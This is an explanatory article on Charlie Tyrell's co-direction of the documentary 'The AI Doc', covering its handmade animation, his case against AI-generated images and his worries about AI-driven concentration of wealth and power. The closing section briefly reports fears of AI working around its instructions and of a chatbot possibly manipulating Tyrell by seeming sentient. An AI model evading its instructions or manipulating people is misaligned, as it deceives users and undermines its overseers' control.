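# Charlie Tyrell on co-directing "The AI Doc" and on the risks of AI

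## Who Charlie Tyrell is and how he and Daniel Roher divided the work

Charlie Tyrell is a Canadian documentary filmmaker based in Toronto. He and Daniel Roher, who won an Academy Award for *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a documentary about the dangers and promise of artificial intelligence and Tyrell's first feature. His earlier shorts include *I Thought I Told You to Shut Up!!* (2015), *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* (2018) and *Broken Orchestra* (2019), according to Killer Movie Reviews. In *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes*, the best known of them, Tyrell tries to work out who his late father was from the objects he left behind. It was shortlisted for an Academy Award in 2019 and won the short-documentary prize at the Canadian Screen Awards, according to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*. He later directed the visual segments of Amanda Mustard's HBO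 documentary *Great Photo, Lovely Life*, according to the biography in Cinemafile's *The AI Doc* (2026).

In *The AI Doc*, Roher is about to become a father and asks researchers, critics and company heads what AI is and where it is going. His interviewees include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The 104-minute film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Park City, Utah, on 27 January 2026, and Focus Features scheduled the US release for 27 March. Tyrell put the number of North American screens at more than 750.

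"Apocaloptimist" joins "apocalypse" and "optimist". In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui says it describes someone who is realistic about the dangers of unregulated AI but still has hope for the technology. Roher explained the term to the Associated Press, in a story SHOOTonline ran as *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026). He expects neither pure good nor the apocalypse but "both at the same time", and he takes comfort in the idea that people can still steer. Tyrell told Bui that he is "fully an apocaloptimist".

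The evidence for Tyrell's views is a small number of interviews, mostly from January to June 2026. *Facing the Future Without Looking Away* (3 April 2026), a 58-minute episode of the director Marcus Mizelle's podcast Past Present Feature, has the most on how the two directors worked. Info-Tech's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative*, an undated podcast that Tyrell recorded with the producer Ted Tremper after the film's release, has more on AI itself and is probably his latest substantial statement. There are also short press interviews, audience sessions at Sundance and at the SXSW festival in Austin, Texas, and a Sundance Collab panel, *Beyond the Hype*, with Valerie Veatch, who directed another AI documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*.

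He gave most of these interviews to promote the film, often with a colleague. The podcast transcripts are machine-made and misspell names, so some quotations from him are approximate. The published summary of the Past Present Feature episode also wrongly credits Tyrell with a sentence from Mizelle's introduction.

### How Tyrell joined the film

The project began with Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, the director and producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, Kwan recalled that a couple of men from Silicon Valley contacted them the week after that film's success at the 2023 Academy Awards. The men asked what Kwan and Wang knew about AI and warned that it was coming fast. Kwan and Wang concluded that the public needed a clear and entertaining introduction to AI, and approached the people behind *Navalny*, whom they had met on the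 awards circuit.

Roher did not want the job. *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Silverstein's report on the Sundance premiere, quotes his first answer as a profane no. He had just made *Navalny*. Even after he started work, he thought for a time that he had made a grave mistake.

Tyrell joined the film through his friend Roher. By Tyrell's account, Kwan told Roher that he wanted to make an AI documentary but was not a documentary director. Roher replied that he would like a co-director for such a film and that Kwan should meet Tyrell. Tyrell insists in both long podcasts that Kwan could have directed it himself. They all met the following week at the office Kwan shares with his directing partner. Tyrell says he joined in about September 2023.

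Kwan was interested in Tyrell because the producers wanted a handmade, emotional film about a cold subject, and Tyrell was known for textured short documentaries and for stop motion. Stop motion is animation made by photographing physical objects and moving them slightly between frames.

### The fatherhood framing

Both directors were about to become fathers for the first time, and their sons' birthdays are a week apart. That coincidence led them to tell the film's story through Roher's question of what world his first child will inherit. They give different accounts of who proposed this framing.

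Tyrell credits Wang with the idea. He told Mizelle that the group was discussing what angle to take, at the first meeting in Kwan's office, when Wang pointed out that both directors were about to have children and asked whether they would put themselves into the film. Roher more or less agreed on the spot. Roher told TheWrap that he was on a Zoom call and "impulsively raised my hand" to suggest telling the story from the perspective of having a baby. He did not mention Wang or a meeting in Kwan's office. Kwan described the shared impending fatherhood as the team's "first 'aha' moment" but did not say whose idea it was. Wang, who was interviewed alongside Kwan, did not claim the idea in the published text.

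It is unclear which version is right. Tyrell's has more detail, and he gains nothing by it, since neither version credits him with the idea. The two accounts may also describe different occasions. Wang could have raised the subject in the office, and Roher could have taken it up or proposed it again on a later call. Both men agree that Roher said yes quickly and without much thought. Bui writes that the film began when Roher learned his wife was pregnant, which is close to the story on screen, but Kwan and Wang say they started the project.

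When Wang asked Tyrell the same question, he answered with what he calls "the coldest no". He had already made an autobiographical film and did not want to make another, and he was more reserved than Roher about taking part at that level. He also thought that two directors, each a father with a baby, would confuse an audience. He said it was "cleaner to just be Daniel" and was happy to stay off camera.

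In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell said that he had the same anxieties and panicked crises as Roher during production and was glad to have had them off camera. He described himself to Bui as "the off camera dad". He told Mizelle that he cannot contribute to a documentary unless something in his own experience suits it, and that his general worries about AI would not have been enough. The fatherhood framing gave him something more personal to contribute.

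The reasoning about the audience was more practical. Tyrell told TheWrap that many viewers would detach from ninety minutes of talking heads, and that the scenes from Roher's life work as "lily pads" between stretches of technical explanation. The framing also gave Roher a question that company heads could not easily answer by talking about policy. According to Silverstein, one of the lines that most struck the Sundance audience was Altman's reply that he was not scared and was expecting a child himself.

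The filmmakers settled on the framing early but took longer to work out how to use it. Daysha Broadway, one of the two main editors, said in Boris FX's *The AI Doc* that she cut about 22 versions of the opening. One intercut the story of how Roher met his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, with Zoom interviews of ordinary couples expecting children. Broadway wanted viewers to laugh before they reached the frightening material. The other main editor, Davis Coombe, thought the pregnancy should come later, as the event that sets the story in motion. Paul Rogers, an additional editor, had already begun moving it later, and it stayed roughly there.

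### Who did what

Tyrell told Mizelle that there were "no set rules of who was doing what and when" and that both directors were constantly involved. The split looks simpler in the finished film, where Roher talks to people on camera and Tyrell does not appear.

Roher conducted the interviews with the heads of the AI companies. Tyrell was not in the room. He thinks he watched over Zoom from Toronto, and he noticed what he took to be the effects of the executives' media training. Broadway and Coombe recalled that Roher painted watercolours of the people he was interviewing and gave each of them the picture. Wang valued Roher's readiness to stop an expert and ask what a phrase meant. She said Tyrell watched for places where the story might feel soulless and looked for a way to make them human.

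Tyrell shaped the material off camera. He ran the animation from the beginning, and the editors brought him new ideas for it. Broadway discussed animation with him when she interviewed for the job. Coombe said most of the sequences had been "brewing and fermenting" since the start in the minds of everyone on the team, especially Tyrell's.

TheWrap's article has the most concise description of how the two divided the work: "Daniel was on the ground interviewing the subjects, being himself." The speaker adds that he cannot do that himself. TheWrap attributes the remark to Roher, but it is almost certainly Tyrell's, because a man does not usually call himself by his first name and then contrast himself with that person. The same article places the conversation at the 2025 Sundance festival, a year before the premiere.

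Other people made decisions alongside Roher and Tyrell. Roher told TheWrap that at times twelve directors, producers and editors were working at once, and he doubted that one director could have made the film. Each of the five producers had a separate concern. Wang was concerned about how AI was worsening environmental and social problems, Diane Becker argued for women and a wider range of voices, and Shane Boris feared that AI would take wisdom out of human life. Tremper had to listen to all of them and the directors, and work out how to fit the pieces into a single film.

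The questions on screen are Roher's, and the film's conclusions had to satisfy a large committee. A position in *The AI Doc* is therefore weak evidence of what Tyrell thinks unless he has also expressed it as his own view.

Most of the collaboration was remote, which Tyrell disliked. He said the team made great progress the few times everyone met in person. Given the choice, he would have had everyone live at a summer camp until the film was finished.

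### Directing a co-director

Because Roher was both a director and the main character, he needed someone to look at him from outside. Tyrell described this part of his job most fully, saying he offered an objective viewpoint on Roher's life. Sometimes Roher thought something was too dull to use, and Tyrell told him it was compelling. At other times Roher was taken with something that Tyrell thought few people would relate to.

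The team had a great deal to choose from, including notebooks, old footage and recordings of Roher's conversations with his wife and parents. Coombe remembered the editors finding more and more of the recordings with Roher's wife as the work went on. Tyrell considered it part of his role to make sure the team did not take this access for granted.

Tyrell's example is a phone call Roher made to his parents in about October 2023, a month or so into his own time on the project. Roher was panicking about what he was learning, and he recorded the conversation. Screen Daily quotes an exchange from the film in which his parents ask what he is working on and he answers, "We're making a movie about the end of the world." Tyrell knew very early that the recording would probably have a place in the film. He liked how unguarded the family sounded. In the film, it plays over images of Roher's studio in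 pieces.

Tyrell also wanted the scene for a structural reason. The film would show Roher in dread for long stretches, and Tyrell thought that dread needed "somewhere to vent". Otherwise viewers would absorb the anxiety and feel lousy, with nothing to do about it. Tyrell calls his own mother when he is worried, and he reasoned that most people would find a man calling his parents familiar. Such calls help whether or not they are about the worry. He hoped the scene would bring some relief even though it resolves nothing.

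But Tyrell kept quiet about it. He told Mizelle that if the team decided at once that the call was in the film, they would force themselves to use it before Roher had had time to think. People may take months to process a conversation like that with their parents. Tyrell did not want anyone to assume they were free to use the recording.

His earlier work helps explain the caution. He had given his close relatives the kind of veto he later gave Roher in the phone call, and was ready to lock *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* away for good if any of them objected. He says the film came very close to never being seen. He also cites Sarah Polley's *Stories We Tell* as the first personal documentary he saw that did not seem self-indulgent, because Polley shared a family story to connect with people rather than to make a spectacle of it.

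The arrangement was awkward in some ways. A documentary subject normally has limited say over the cut, but Roher had a director's say over everything, including the material about himself. Tyrell, meanwhile, was forming a plan, without telling Roher, for some of Roher's most private material. Tyrell presents this as tact, and it probably was, since Roher could have refused at any later point, but this is only Tyrell's account. On No Film School's podcast *The AI Doc Breakdown*, Tyrell and both editors also discussed the complications of having a co-director as a subject.

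The editors built up Roher's character as well. Broadway thought of him as the audience and cut to his face when an interviewee said something viewers would need to absorb. By the end, Coombe wanted one camera on Roher throughout every interview. He acknowledged that many of the reaction shots come from other moments in the interviews, though he said the best are genuine.

### Schedule, scale and a subject that kept changing

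Tyrell says the plan was to finish in about eight months, so that the film could come out before the US election of November 2024. Other members of the team remember a plan of about a year. Tyrell says the film actually took two and a half years, while the Associated Press says almost three. The Associated Press may be counting from the first conversations after the 2023 Academy Awards, and Tyrell from when he joined that September.

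Three weeks after the awards, Tremper, whose job was to persuade people to appear, sent more than 80 emails to industry leaders and got six replies. Those six contacts, and many off-the-record conversations, eventually led to the company heads. Silverstein reports that the team held preliminary interviews with roughly 140 people and that Roher then interviewed more than 40 for the film. Tyrell told Mizelle that the transcripts came to 3,500 pages, but added that he could not remember the statistics. Tremper and the Associated Press both give 3,300, which is the more reliable number.

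Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are not in the film. Silverstein writes that both declined, but Tyrell says Musk agreed through a third party. By Tyrell's account, the team got Musk's number, texted him repeatedly and stood ready to film at a day's notice, but he stopped answering.

The team shot, edited and animated the film at the same time. Asked what had been hardest, Tyrell first mentioned working remotely and the technical difficulty of the visuals, then changed his mind. "The hardest thing just really was the story," he said. Borrowing a comparison from Roher, he said it was like being told to make a film about transportation, which could cover aeroplanes, engines or the upholstery of seats. The team wanted an overview for people who would rather not think about AI at all, so most of the work was deciding what to leave out. They also felt pressure to be accurate. Tyrell feared that if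 viewers could easily dismiss the film, they would dismiss the subject too.

AI kept changing while the team made the film. Becker told the Associated Press that the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it", and one interviewee predicted that it would be stale by its release. Tyrell told Bui that the task was to find "the evergreen version of the story". The team responded mainly by spending less time on what AI systems could do and more on why companies were building them so quickly. Kwan said they set out to examine the economic, political and ideological motives. Wang thought the usual question of whether AI is good or bad was badly put, because AI is both. He saw the problem as the race to release it as fast as possible.

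That choice meant losing scenes. One early version showed Roher at a computer, trying generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material) for the first time. He asked for a picture of a monster made of excrement, and the result surprised, then confused, then terrified him. By the time the editors had to fix the opening, Coombe said, everybody had done something similar and the scene no longer interested anyone. Facts that had seemed essential at the start had become common knowledge, and the filmmakers needed room for new worries.

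The company heads took so long to agree that Coombe, who worked on the film for about 15 months, joined before any of them had been interviewed. The delay helped the editors structure the film. They held the executives back until late, when viewers would be wanting answers, rather than scattering them throughout as they might otherwise have done. This gave some plot to what Coombe called an "otherwise academic essay".

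Tyrell thinks the search for an evergreen version succeeded, within limits. He acknowledged to Bui that the film would have looked very different if they had released it a year earlier, and would look different again a year later. He said he was glad of the release date because Anthropic was in the news that month and some of what people say in the film suited the moment.

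## Why the film was made by hand, and Tyrell's case against AI-made images

Tyrell's team made most of the visuals in *The AI Doc* in stop motion. On Past Present Feature, Mizelle asked whether he chose it as a contrast with digital technology. Tyrell said he did not know if the contrast "drove the choice, but it helped the choice". He said people encounter AI on glossy monitors, while stop motion is "so undeniably handmade". He also described himself as an analogue person who needs to put his hands on things.

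Tyrell told POV Magazine that human messiness is warm and endearing, and that he wanted people to see "fingerprints on a puppet, little mistakes, and little errors". He thinks audiences connect with a real object because they can feel its weight. Animation also let the film show what Roher was feeling. Tyrell called all this "just an aesthetic choice", though in the same answer he said part of the aim was to be antithetical to AI.

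Lowell Meyer, one of the two cinematographers, recalled in No Film School's *Lowell A. Meyer’s Visual Rebellion* that the camera crew also wanted "to make a movie AI could not have made". He left lighting stands in shot and moved equipment between interviews so that no two would look identical. Tyrell encouraged him to add sudden zooms and fast pans, Meyer said in Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc*, to give the directors and editors livelier transitions between shots. In one interview, Meyer swung the handheld camera round to Roher just as Roher answered a long account of AI risk with "That sounds bad", which Meyer says always gets a big laugh.

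Taken literally, Meyer's aim is hard to meet, because AI systems can imitate film grain, smudges and jerky movement. A fingerprint on a puppet cannot prove to a viewer that a person made it. Tyrell told POV Magazine that in September 2023 image generators produced dreamlike or nightmarish versions of whatever he typed, and that mistakes such as a sixth finger had since become rare. He has a better argument, about what people get out of doing the work, which holds even if nobody can see the difference on screen.

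### Building the puppets and sets

The team started the designs with scans of drawings from Roher's notebooks, then used his art studio, then objects that might have come from either. Tyrell wanted everything to seem to come out of Roher's brain and the "purgatory" he was in while making the film.

One of the most difficult pieces was a puppet that Tyrell calls the "magical computer box", a metal box with a face made of one-centimetre cubes held in place by small magnets. The cubes work like pixels, except that a person had to position each one. Between frames, the animators took all of them off and put them back in a different orientation, so the whole face changes in every frame. Tyrell told Mizelle he would "take the blame" for doing it that way.

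He did not mention a frame rate, but a rough calculation shows how much labour the animation could take. Films normally run at 24 frames a second, and stop-motion animators often hold each picture for two frames, so each second of film needs 12 pictures. At that rate, a five-second shot of the box needs 60 arrangements of the face. If the face had 100 cubes, a number chosen only for illustration, the animators would have to place cubes 6,000 times. A new picture for every frame would double both totals.

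Professional studios are not much faster. In *3 Seconds a Day*, a blog post for Britain's National Science and Media Museum, Elliott says the Wallace and Gromit films took years of skilled work, which yielded only a few seconds of usable footage at a time. At the rate in the title, five seconds of film would take more than one and a half working days.

Stop-motion sets are usually miniatures, but Tyrell's team rebuilt Roher's studio in Toronto at full size, and the set turned out to be "gigantic and hard to move". It is in pieces during the call to Roher's parents because by then, Tyrell said, so much of Roher's life had broken apart. Roher's drawings also flash past in this scene, which Tyrell thought was a great way to illustrate an existential crisis.

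The "anxiety mountain" belongs to the same stretch of the film. By this point viewers have spent a long time in Roher's studio and notebooks, so Tyrell wanted everything to start piling up. The team built the mountain from the notebooks, artwork, model trains and assorted junk that Roher had been dragging along with him. They searched for a long time for the model-railway figure that looked most like Roher and added it to the pile. The mountain is about five feet tall and now sits in a shed north of Toronto. Tyrell offered it to any listener willing to collect it.

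The sequence about an AI utopia is computer animation, but it also began with physical objects. The animator, Michael (the podcast transcript garbles his surname), put some of Roher's drawings on cardboard backdrops. He then made digital copies of the physical props and moved through the world they formed, eventually into space.

Computers were therefore part of the handmade method. No Film School's summary of its podcast with Tyrell and the editors lists Blender (3D animation), After Effects (combining layers of images) and Dragonframe (capturing stop motion one frame at a time). In all three, a person still decides where things go and how they move.

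### What "no AI" meant

According to the same summary, the team deliberately kept AI out of the film's creative workflow. Tyrell was more exact on Info-Tech's podcast, saying that nobody used AI with the intention of putting its output on screen. The film does contain AI-generated images, but he said they are either labeled or, in most cases, come from archive footage and news reports. Tremper said that the film has no generative AI "that's not labeled as generative AI". These descriptions do not quite match, since Tyrell's would allow an unlabeled archive clip.

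AI could also appear as a subject, as in Meyer's recreation of Roher's first try at an image generator. The generator's images were evidence of what the technology did, so using them differs from having a generator illustrate an expert's point.

The team used AI more freely off screen. Tyrell said they tried some of the tools to learn about them and to research possible stories. When a new tool came out, they considered whether to cover it in the film. His example was apparently Sora, OpenAI's video generator, though the name is garbled in the transcript. Tremper used every tool he could and tried to understand how each worked.

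They also used software to transcribe interviews, including transcription services and Adobe's automatic tool for the rushes, the unedited footage. Tremper brought this up himself because he thinks filmmakers should be able to ask each other what they used without embarrassment. He wants them to distinguish generative AI from other machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. Automatic transcription helps an editor find a sentence and adds no picture to the film, but it can also do work that people used to be paid for, so the team's rule did more to protect the authorship of the images than to protect every job.

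Tremper sees the same difficulty in older films. Peter Jackson used software to fill the armies of *The Lord of the Rings* with digital orcs, which arguably deprived thousands of extras of a day's work. But Tremper doubts that the production could have afforded to hire them. Tyrell also treated background orcs as a lesser matter when he criticised generated video.

The film reportedly has an end credit forbidding anyone to use it to train AI, but this is unconfirmed. The report is consistent with a panel, presented by Adobe, that Becker, Tremper and both directors gave in Park City on 23 January 2026. However, the panel's listing, Sundance Film Festival's *Anatomy of a Doc* (2026), does not mention the credit.

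### "My work is me doing it"

Tyrell's main objection to generating images is that it skips the part of filmmaking he values. He told Info-Tech's host, Geoff Nielsen, that he could turn a picture of an actor into a 3D model, type an instruction and get a piece of video, but he likes to find an actor, hand over the material and see what the actor does with it. For him, that experience is the making, and the film is the result. Generating a video goes straight to the result, and he asked, with an expletive, what the point of that was. He objected to software that does his work for him on the same grounds, saying "my work is me doing it."

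Tyrell told Mizelle that working with stop-motion animators is like working with actors. He supplies a script and a set, and each animator brings a personality to the shot and takes it in a direction he had not planned. Several of them worked on *The AI Doc*, with a Toronto studio he had used before. An AI image generator can also surprise its user, but even a better one would not give Tyrell this kind of collaboration.

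He also objects to some AI video as a matter of taste, though he admitted this might sound snobbish. It strikes him as "a little low class". He described clips in which someone makes famous characters from two different franchises fight. Such a clip illustrates an idea, he said, but does not tell him much of a story. This objection is weaker because it applies just as well to a bad film made by hand.

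Tyrell also said that artists he knows, including some who love new tools, have become critical of the energy AI uses and the human labour behind it. The labour he had in mind was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. He said much of this rating takes place in the Global South. Some of his friends and colleagues have responded by making AI-generated images taboo in their own work. He sees this as a way for artists to gain some power over a technology that, as one of the film's interviewees remarked, seemed to come for the arts first.

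Tyrell does not apply the taboo to every use of AI in film. When POV Magazine asked whether generative AI could ever have an ethical place in film, he mentioned *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a series that used AI to recreate Warhol's voice and disclosed it at the start. He thought using AI this way suited the series because Warhol was always trying new devices.

### What Nielsen, Roher and Tremper said

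Nielsen thought it would be strange to drag storytellers "through the mud" for using generative tools to do things they could not otherwise do. He objected to someone asking a chatbot what the movie should be and having it write the script too. He and Tyrell disagree mainly about values, since Nielsen judges a tool by what it adds to the story and Tyrell cares about the work it replaces. They could agree on how a director made a film and still disagree about whether anything important was lost by generating the pictures.

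Roher told POV Magazine that his concern is deception. He thinks viewers should know what they are looking at, and that passing off a fake as authentic should be as unacceptable as plagiarism. He cited the criticism of Morgan Neville for using an AI voice in a documentary about Anthony Bourdain. Roher is more open to an AI-generated image if a large on-screen marker identifies it and it makes sense as an aesthetic choice. He also uses AI for research when he writes. A label would address his objection but not Tyrell's, because a labelled image still skips the process of making it. That is also a difference of values, but the two men are close in practice, since both accept some disclosed uses and they followed the same rule in their own film.

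For three years, Tremper heard people insist that AI would never get hands right, produce sound or show legible text. He called such predictions "deadly mistakes" because they falsely reassure artists that nothing can replace them. He compared them to the old complaints that digital cameras would never reproduce the grain of film and that hip-hop producers who sampled records were not making music. He said artists should assume AI will be able to do the work and fight now for consent, payment and transparency.

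Tyrell agreed that people should assume AI will do everything its makers promise, although he expects progress to taper off as it runs into resource limits. That assumption weakens the hope of making a film that AI could not make. It does not affect his argument about process, because a machine that can build a perfect cube-faced puppet does not give him the experience of building one.

Tremper argued that generative AI is not just the next sampler, because a musician chooses a sample, while a model recombines all of its training data, much of it stolen, without any choice or intention. His claim about choice goes too far. A director who generates a hundred versions of a shot and keeps one has made a choice, even if it is a smaller one than building the shot. His point about training data is stronger. He uses "stolen" for material that companies took without permission, and he wants its creators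 to be paid.

Tyrell thinks an ethical image generator is possible but does not believe one exists yet. Companies sometimes tell him they have built a "vegan" model using only licensed pictures. When he asks which foundation model, the large general system underneath, it runs on, some do not know what that is. He compares them to friendly car salesmen who have no idea that every car on the lot is stolen. Developers could show what went into a given model by publishing their sources, but what they owe the people whose work they used is a question of values, not fact.

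### Who will still get handmade films

Tyrell expects audiences to largely decide whether AI-made films catch on. He told POV Magazine that if people want stories that AI can produce faster and more cheaply, someone will make them. He cited Darren Aronofsky's *On This Day…1776*, which he described as entirely AI-generated. He did not claim to know whether the practice would become taboo, become fashionable or take over.

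Tyrell is not very confident that audiences will choose handmade work. He pointed out to Nielsen that most people buy quick, cheap furniture and food because they cannot afford bespoke versions. He fears that handmade film will become a luxury for "hoity toity people", after a century in which cinema was a people's medium. The prediction that "audiences will decide" is therefore less comforting than it sounds, since someone might prefer a handmade film but be unable to afford one.

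Kwan's own start in film suggests that cheap tools can also open filmmaking to more people. According to Book and Film Globe's *At Sundance, Filmmaking and the Festival Contemplate Apocalypse and Rebirth Collide*, he credits AI-enhanced software with helping him begin making films in high school. It helped him with rotoscoping, which means tracing figures frame by frame, and with generating in-between images. But Tyrell is worried about who will be able to watch handmade films, and those could still be only for the rich even if cheap tools let more people make films.

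Although Roher tolerates labelled AI images, he expects fewer films and fewer writers, directors and cinematographers. Tyrell told Mizelle that he sometimes wonders whether he went into the right field, partly because of AI and partly because he thinks cinemas are dying. He also complained to POV Magazine that technology in general has shortened the time people have to make things and the time audiences spend with them.

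By the autumn of 2026 some filmmakers were openly defending AI tools. Loving (2026), reporting from an industry conference in *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, wrote that the director Eliza McNitt said the tools help her communicate more clearly with her crew. Tyrell's objection does not obviously apply to that use, because the crew still makes the film. The filmmakers behind the documentary *The End of Times* went further. In the International Documentary Association's *The Synthesis* (2026), they discussed using AI to reimagine how people think about family, memory and history, and treated working with AI as part of the process.

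## How making the film changed Tyrell's view of AI risk

Public alarm about AI was growing when the project began in 2023. Tyrell told Info-Tech's host, Nielsen, that at the time he was "probably trying to be a little bit dismissive" of the hyperbole, and that many people, himself included to some degree, were wilfully ignoring the issue. Then he learned he was going to be a father. Talk of a drastically different future was "suddenly a different thing" when he was about to bring a child into it.

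He also says he already had fears in 2023, though they were mostly instinctive. The two accounts are consistent if he was trying to dismiss something that bothered him, and the word "trying" suggests he was. But he gave both accounts almost three years later, after making a film on the subject, and people often misremember how worried they used to be.

### What he said in 2026

Killer Movie Reviews opened an audio interview on 24 March 2026 by asking Tyrell how his views had changed during production. Mizelle asked him much the same question in the 3 April episode of Past Present Feature. Tyrell said he wished he could report a eureka moment. His feelings seemed to change every day, but in general he felt "the same", and maybe "a little bit less confused". He still sometimes felt overwhelmed and anxious about where AI was going, but he now knew enough of the basics to keep learning, and he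 was not afraid to.

Two days later, uInterview published a video interview with Tyrell. According to its summary on Ground News, *Director Charlie Tyrell On Promise & Extinction-Level Threats From AI* (2026), the biggest thing he learned was how much the goal matters to the companies and "how driven they are".

Tyrell spoke to Nielsen last, probably in May or early June, since Tremper mentions in the episode something that had happened by the end of April, and the recording was online by mid-June. Tyrell said the dread was "still there" and that his view was, oddly, very similar to the one he started with, but he now had information as well as instinct. Some of his fears had proved justified, and he better understood how AI works and what it would take to change it.

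Nielsen then asked whether knowing more, and being a father, had made him less alarmist about AI. Tyrell's answer was an informed no. He had expected to guide his son partly from memory, since he had been a boy himself and knew which worries would pass. He thinks AI makes that harder because the world is changing too fast for his own experience to be much use. He recalled older relatives who had known people without plumbing or electricity. Those changes took many decades, whereas much of the change from AI has happened in his toddler's lifetime. He called this a matter of acceptance, and said it was "not all bad".

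Nielsen suggested that parents may always have been in this position and are only now noticing it. Tyrell had already partly agreed, saying that every generation grows up in a different world from its parents. They disagree about whether the speed of change is new. Fast adoption alone does not answer that question, because a technology can spread quickly and still leave most of childhood unchanged.

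Tyrell's account is consistent from April to June. His level of worry stayed about the same, but his reasons for it became more definite. That could mean the evidence supported his first instinct, or that he gave more weight to whatever confirmed it. His talk of "validation" fits both explanations. He did hear the other side at length, since the team interviewed enthusiasts as well as critics.

### How his path differs from Roher's

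Roher's opinions change a lot in the film. Bui describes a journey from doomer to optimist to apocaloptimist. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* gives the same order, with the risks first, then the opportunities, and an ending somewhere in between. Tyrell, by contrast, says he finished close to where he began, and he does not mention a period when the optimists won him over.

Roher and Tyrell also felt differently about AI at the start. Roher says in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* that fear was the main reason he wanted to make the film, and that he recruited similarly anxious colleagues. Tyrell remembers trying to play the subject down. Their views were closest during production, when, as Tyrell told POV Magazine, he had all of Roher's anxieties and was also trying to figure out what AI would do to filmmaking.

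Roher's journey in the film is partly a device for the audience. He told the Associated Press, in a story SHOOTonline ran, that the film casts him as "sort of a proxy for everyone". He hears the worst, cheers up and then settles on a middle view, which gives viewers a story to follow. Tyrell helped construct that story, but it is not a record of Tyrell's own experience.

### Wealth and power

When Nielsen asked which scenarios still worried him, Tyrell said that a lot of it was "the ever growing wealth gap". He said companies presented AI as a tool that everyone could use to help themselves, but as users grow from hundreds to millions to billions, their use is "funneling towards" corporations and the people who run them. Those people are powerful because they are rich, and they become more powerful. At a certain point they can influence governments and much else that makes life sustainable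 and peaceful. It scares him that power "is concentrating, through this technology".

To illustrate the first part of this, suppose ten million people each pay a company $20 a month for a subscription. That is a modest expense for one person, but it brings the company $2.4 billion a year. Every subscriber could be getting good value, and the company would still end up with far more money and influence than any of them. Pointing out that AI is useful therefore doesn't answer Tyrell, because the gap can widen even while everyone gains.

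A better objection is that revenue is not profit. If many companies could sell equally good systems, competition would push prices down and users would keep more of the benefit. Tyrell partly answers this later in the conversation. He says that AI needs resources, and that for now anyone with enough money can buy them despite the limits in place. The wealthiest companies get there first because they can pay the fees and, if necessary, the fines. Although he does not connect his two remarks himself, together they describe a loop in which money buys the resources to build AI, AI brings in users, and users bring in more money. The loop would weaken if good systems became cheap to build.

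Tremper, who shares Tyrell's concern about inequality, explained how businesses might become dependent on AI suppliers. He said companies are replacing workers, whose salaries they control, with AI agents, whose price the supplier controls. Once a business has lost the people who could do the work without AI, it has to pay what the supplier asks. A shop that sells someone a hammer cannot take it back or multiply the price afterwards, but a company that sells access to AI can do both. Tremper compared this to ride-hailing apps, which he said attracted passengers with $20 airport trips that now cost $120.

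Tremper's example was Uber itself. He said its chief technology officer had reported that the company's programmers used up their whole 2026 budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, by the end of April. That shows heavy use and poor budgeting, but it does not yet show that Uber could not go back, which Tremper's argument depends on.

Tyrell's own example of power without consent is smaller. He complained to POV Magazine that Google now puts an AI answer above its search results and an AI companion he never asked for in Google Docs. He thinks social media is worse because people do not "get to vote on what features are added". It bothers him that a few companies decide on these features and everyone else finds out when they appear.

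He considers AI especially worrying in this respect because it will be hard to avoid. On Past Present Feature he compared it first to plastic and social media, then settled on oil, because oil is in almost everything people touch. The comparison matters to his argument because an industry has less power over people who can refuse its product. He said many people want to hear the one thing they need to know about AI and then never hear about it again, but he does not think that will happen. Rich companies influenced governments long before AI, though, and here Tyrell is extending a familiar complaint about business.

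Like Tyrell, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who appears in the film, objects to a few people making the decisions about AI. Harris told TheWrap that eight people are choosing the world eight billion will live in "without their consent". Of the film's interviewees, Tyrell most recommends Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*. He told Nielsen that she was among the best informed and more rounded than those who seemed to know little of life outside the tech bubble. He said that both her interview and her book leave room for outcomes that benefit people.

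No Film School's page for its podcast quotes a guest as saying that AI is not "the big bad" and that "the people are the big bad," but it does not name the speaker. It could have been Tyrell, whom the remark would suit, or either of the editors Coombe and Broadway, who were also guests.

### Extinction

Human extinction is a main theme of *The AI Doc*. SLUG Magazine summarised the film's pessimistic side as a surveillance state that could end with humanity wiped out, and Bui mentions interviewees who expect AI to devastate society within five to ten years. Tyrell says much less about extinction. In his two long podcasts, he does not estimate how likely it is or explain how AI might cause it. When Nielsen asked him about scenarios, he talked about wealth instead.

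Neither the headline of the uInterview piece nor the opening clip of Info-Tech's episode is evidence that Tyrell expects people to die out. The headline pairs his name with "extinction-level threats", but the remark quoted in the piece's summary is about how driven the companies are. The Info-Tech clip, about the "abrupt extermination" of humanity, appears to come from the film.

His reticence also does not show that he thinks the danger is small. He may worry about it but prefer to talk about a harm he understands better. He expects limited resources to slow AI's progress, which is somewhat relevant, though he does not make the connection. Arguments that AI could kill everyone usually assume systems much more capable than people, so a limit on progress would be reassuring only if it took effect before AI became that capable. Tyrell has not said when he expects that to happen.

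Tyrell's fear about power does not depend on AI improving, because a company could become rich enough to influence a government by selling systems no more capable than the ones he was using in 2026.

### Deception and sentience

Mizelle told Tyrell that the part of the film that scared him most was AI working around its instructions. Tyrell replied by citing an archive clip in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that AI learned everything it knows from us. Tyrell said that people know how to deceive and manipulate each other and how to get the reactions they want.

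Tyrell then recalled another interview, for which the interviewer had asked a chatbot what it would want to ask him. In Tyrell's paraphrase, the chatbot asked whether the filmmakers, who had thought so much about their audience, had ever considered how an AI would feel about the film. He was amazed at first, then wondered whether the chatbot was "just manipulating" him by stringing together the right words to sound sentient. He said "we don't know yet" whether it really thinks and believes anything or had only produced a more provocative question.

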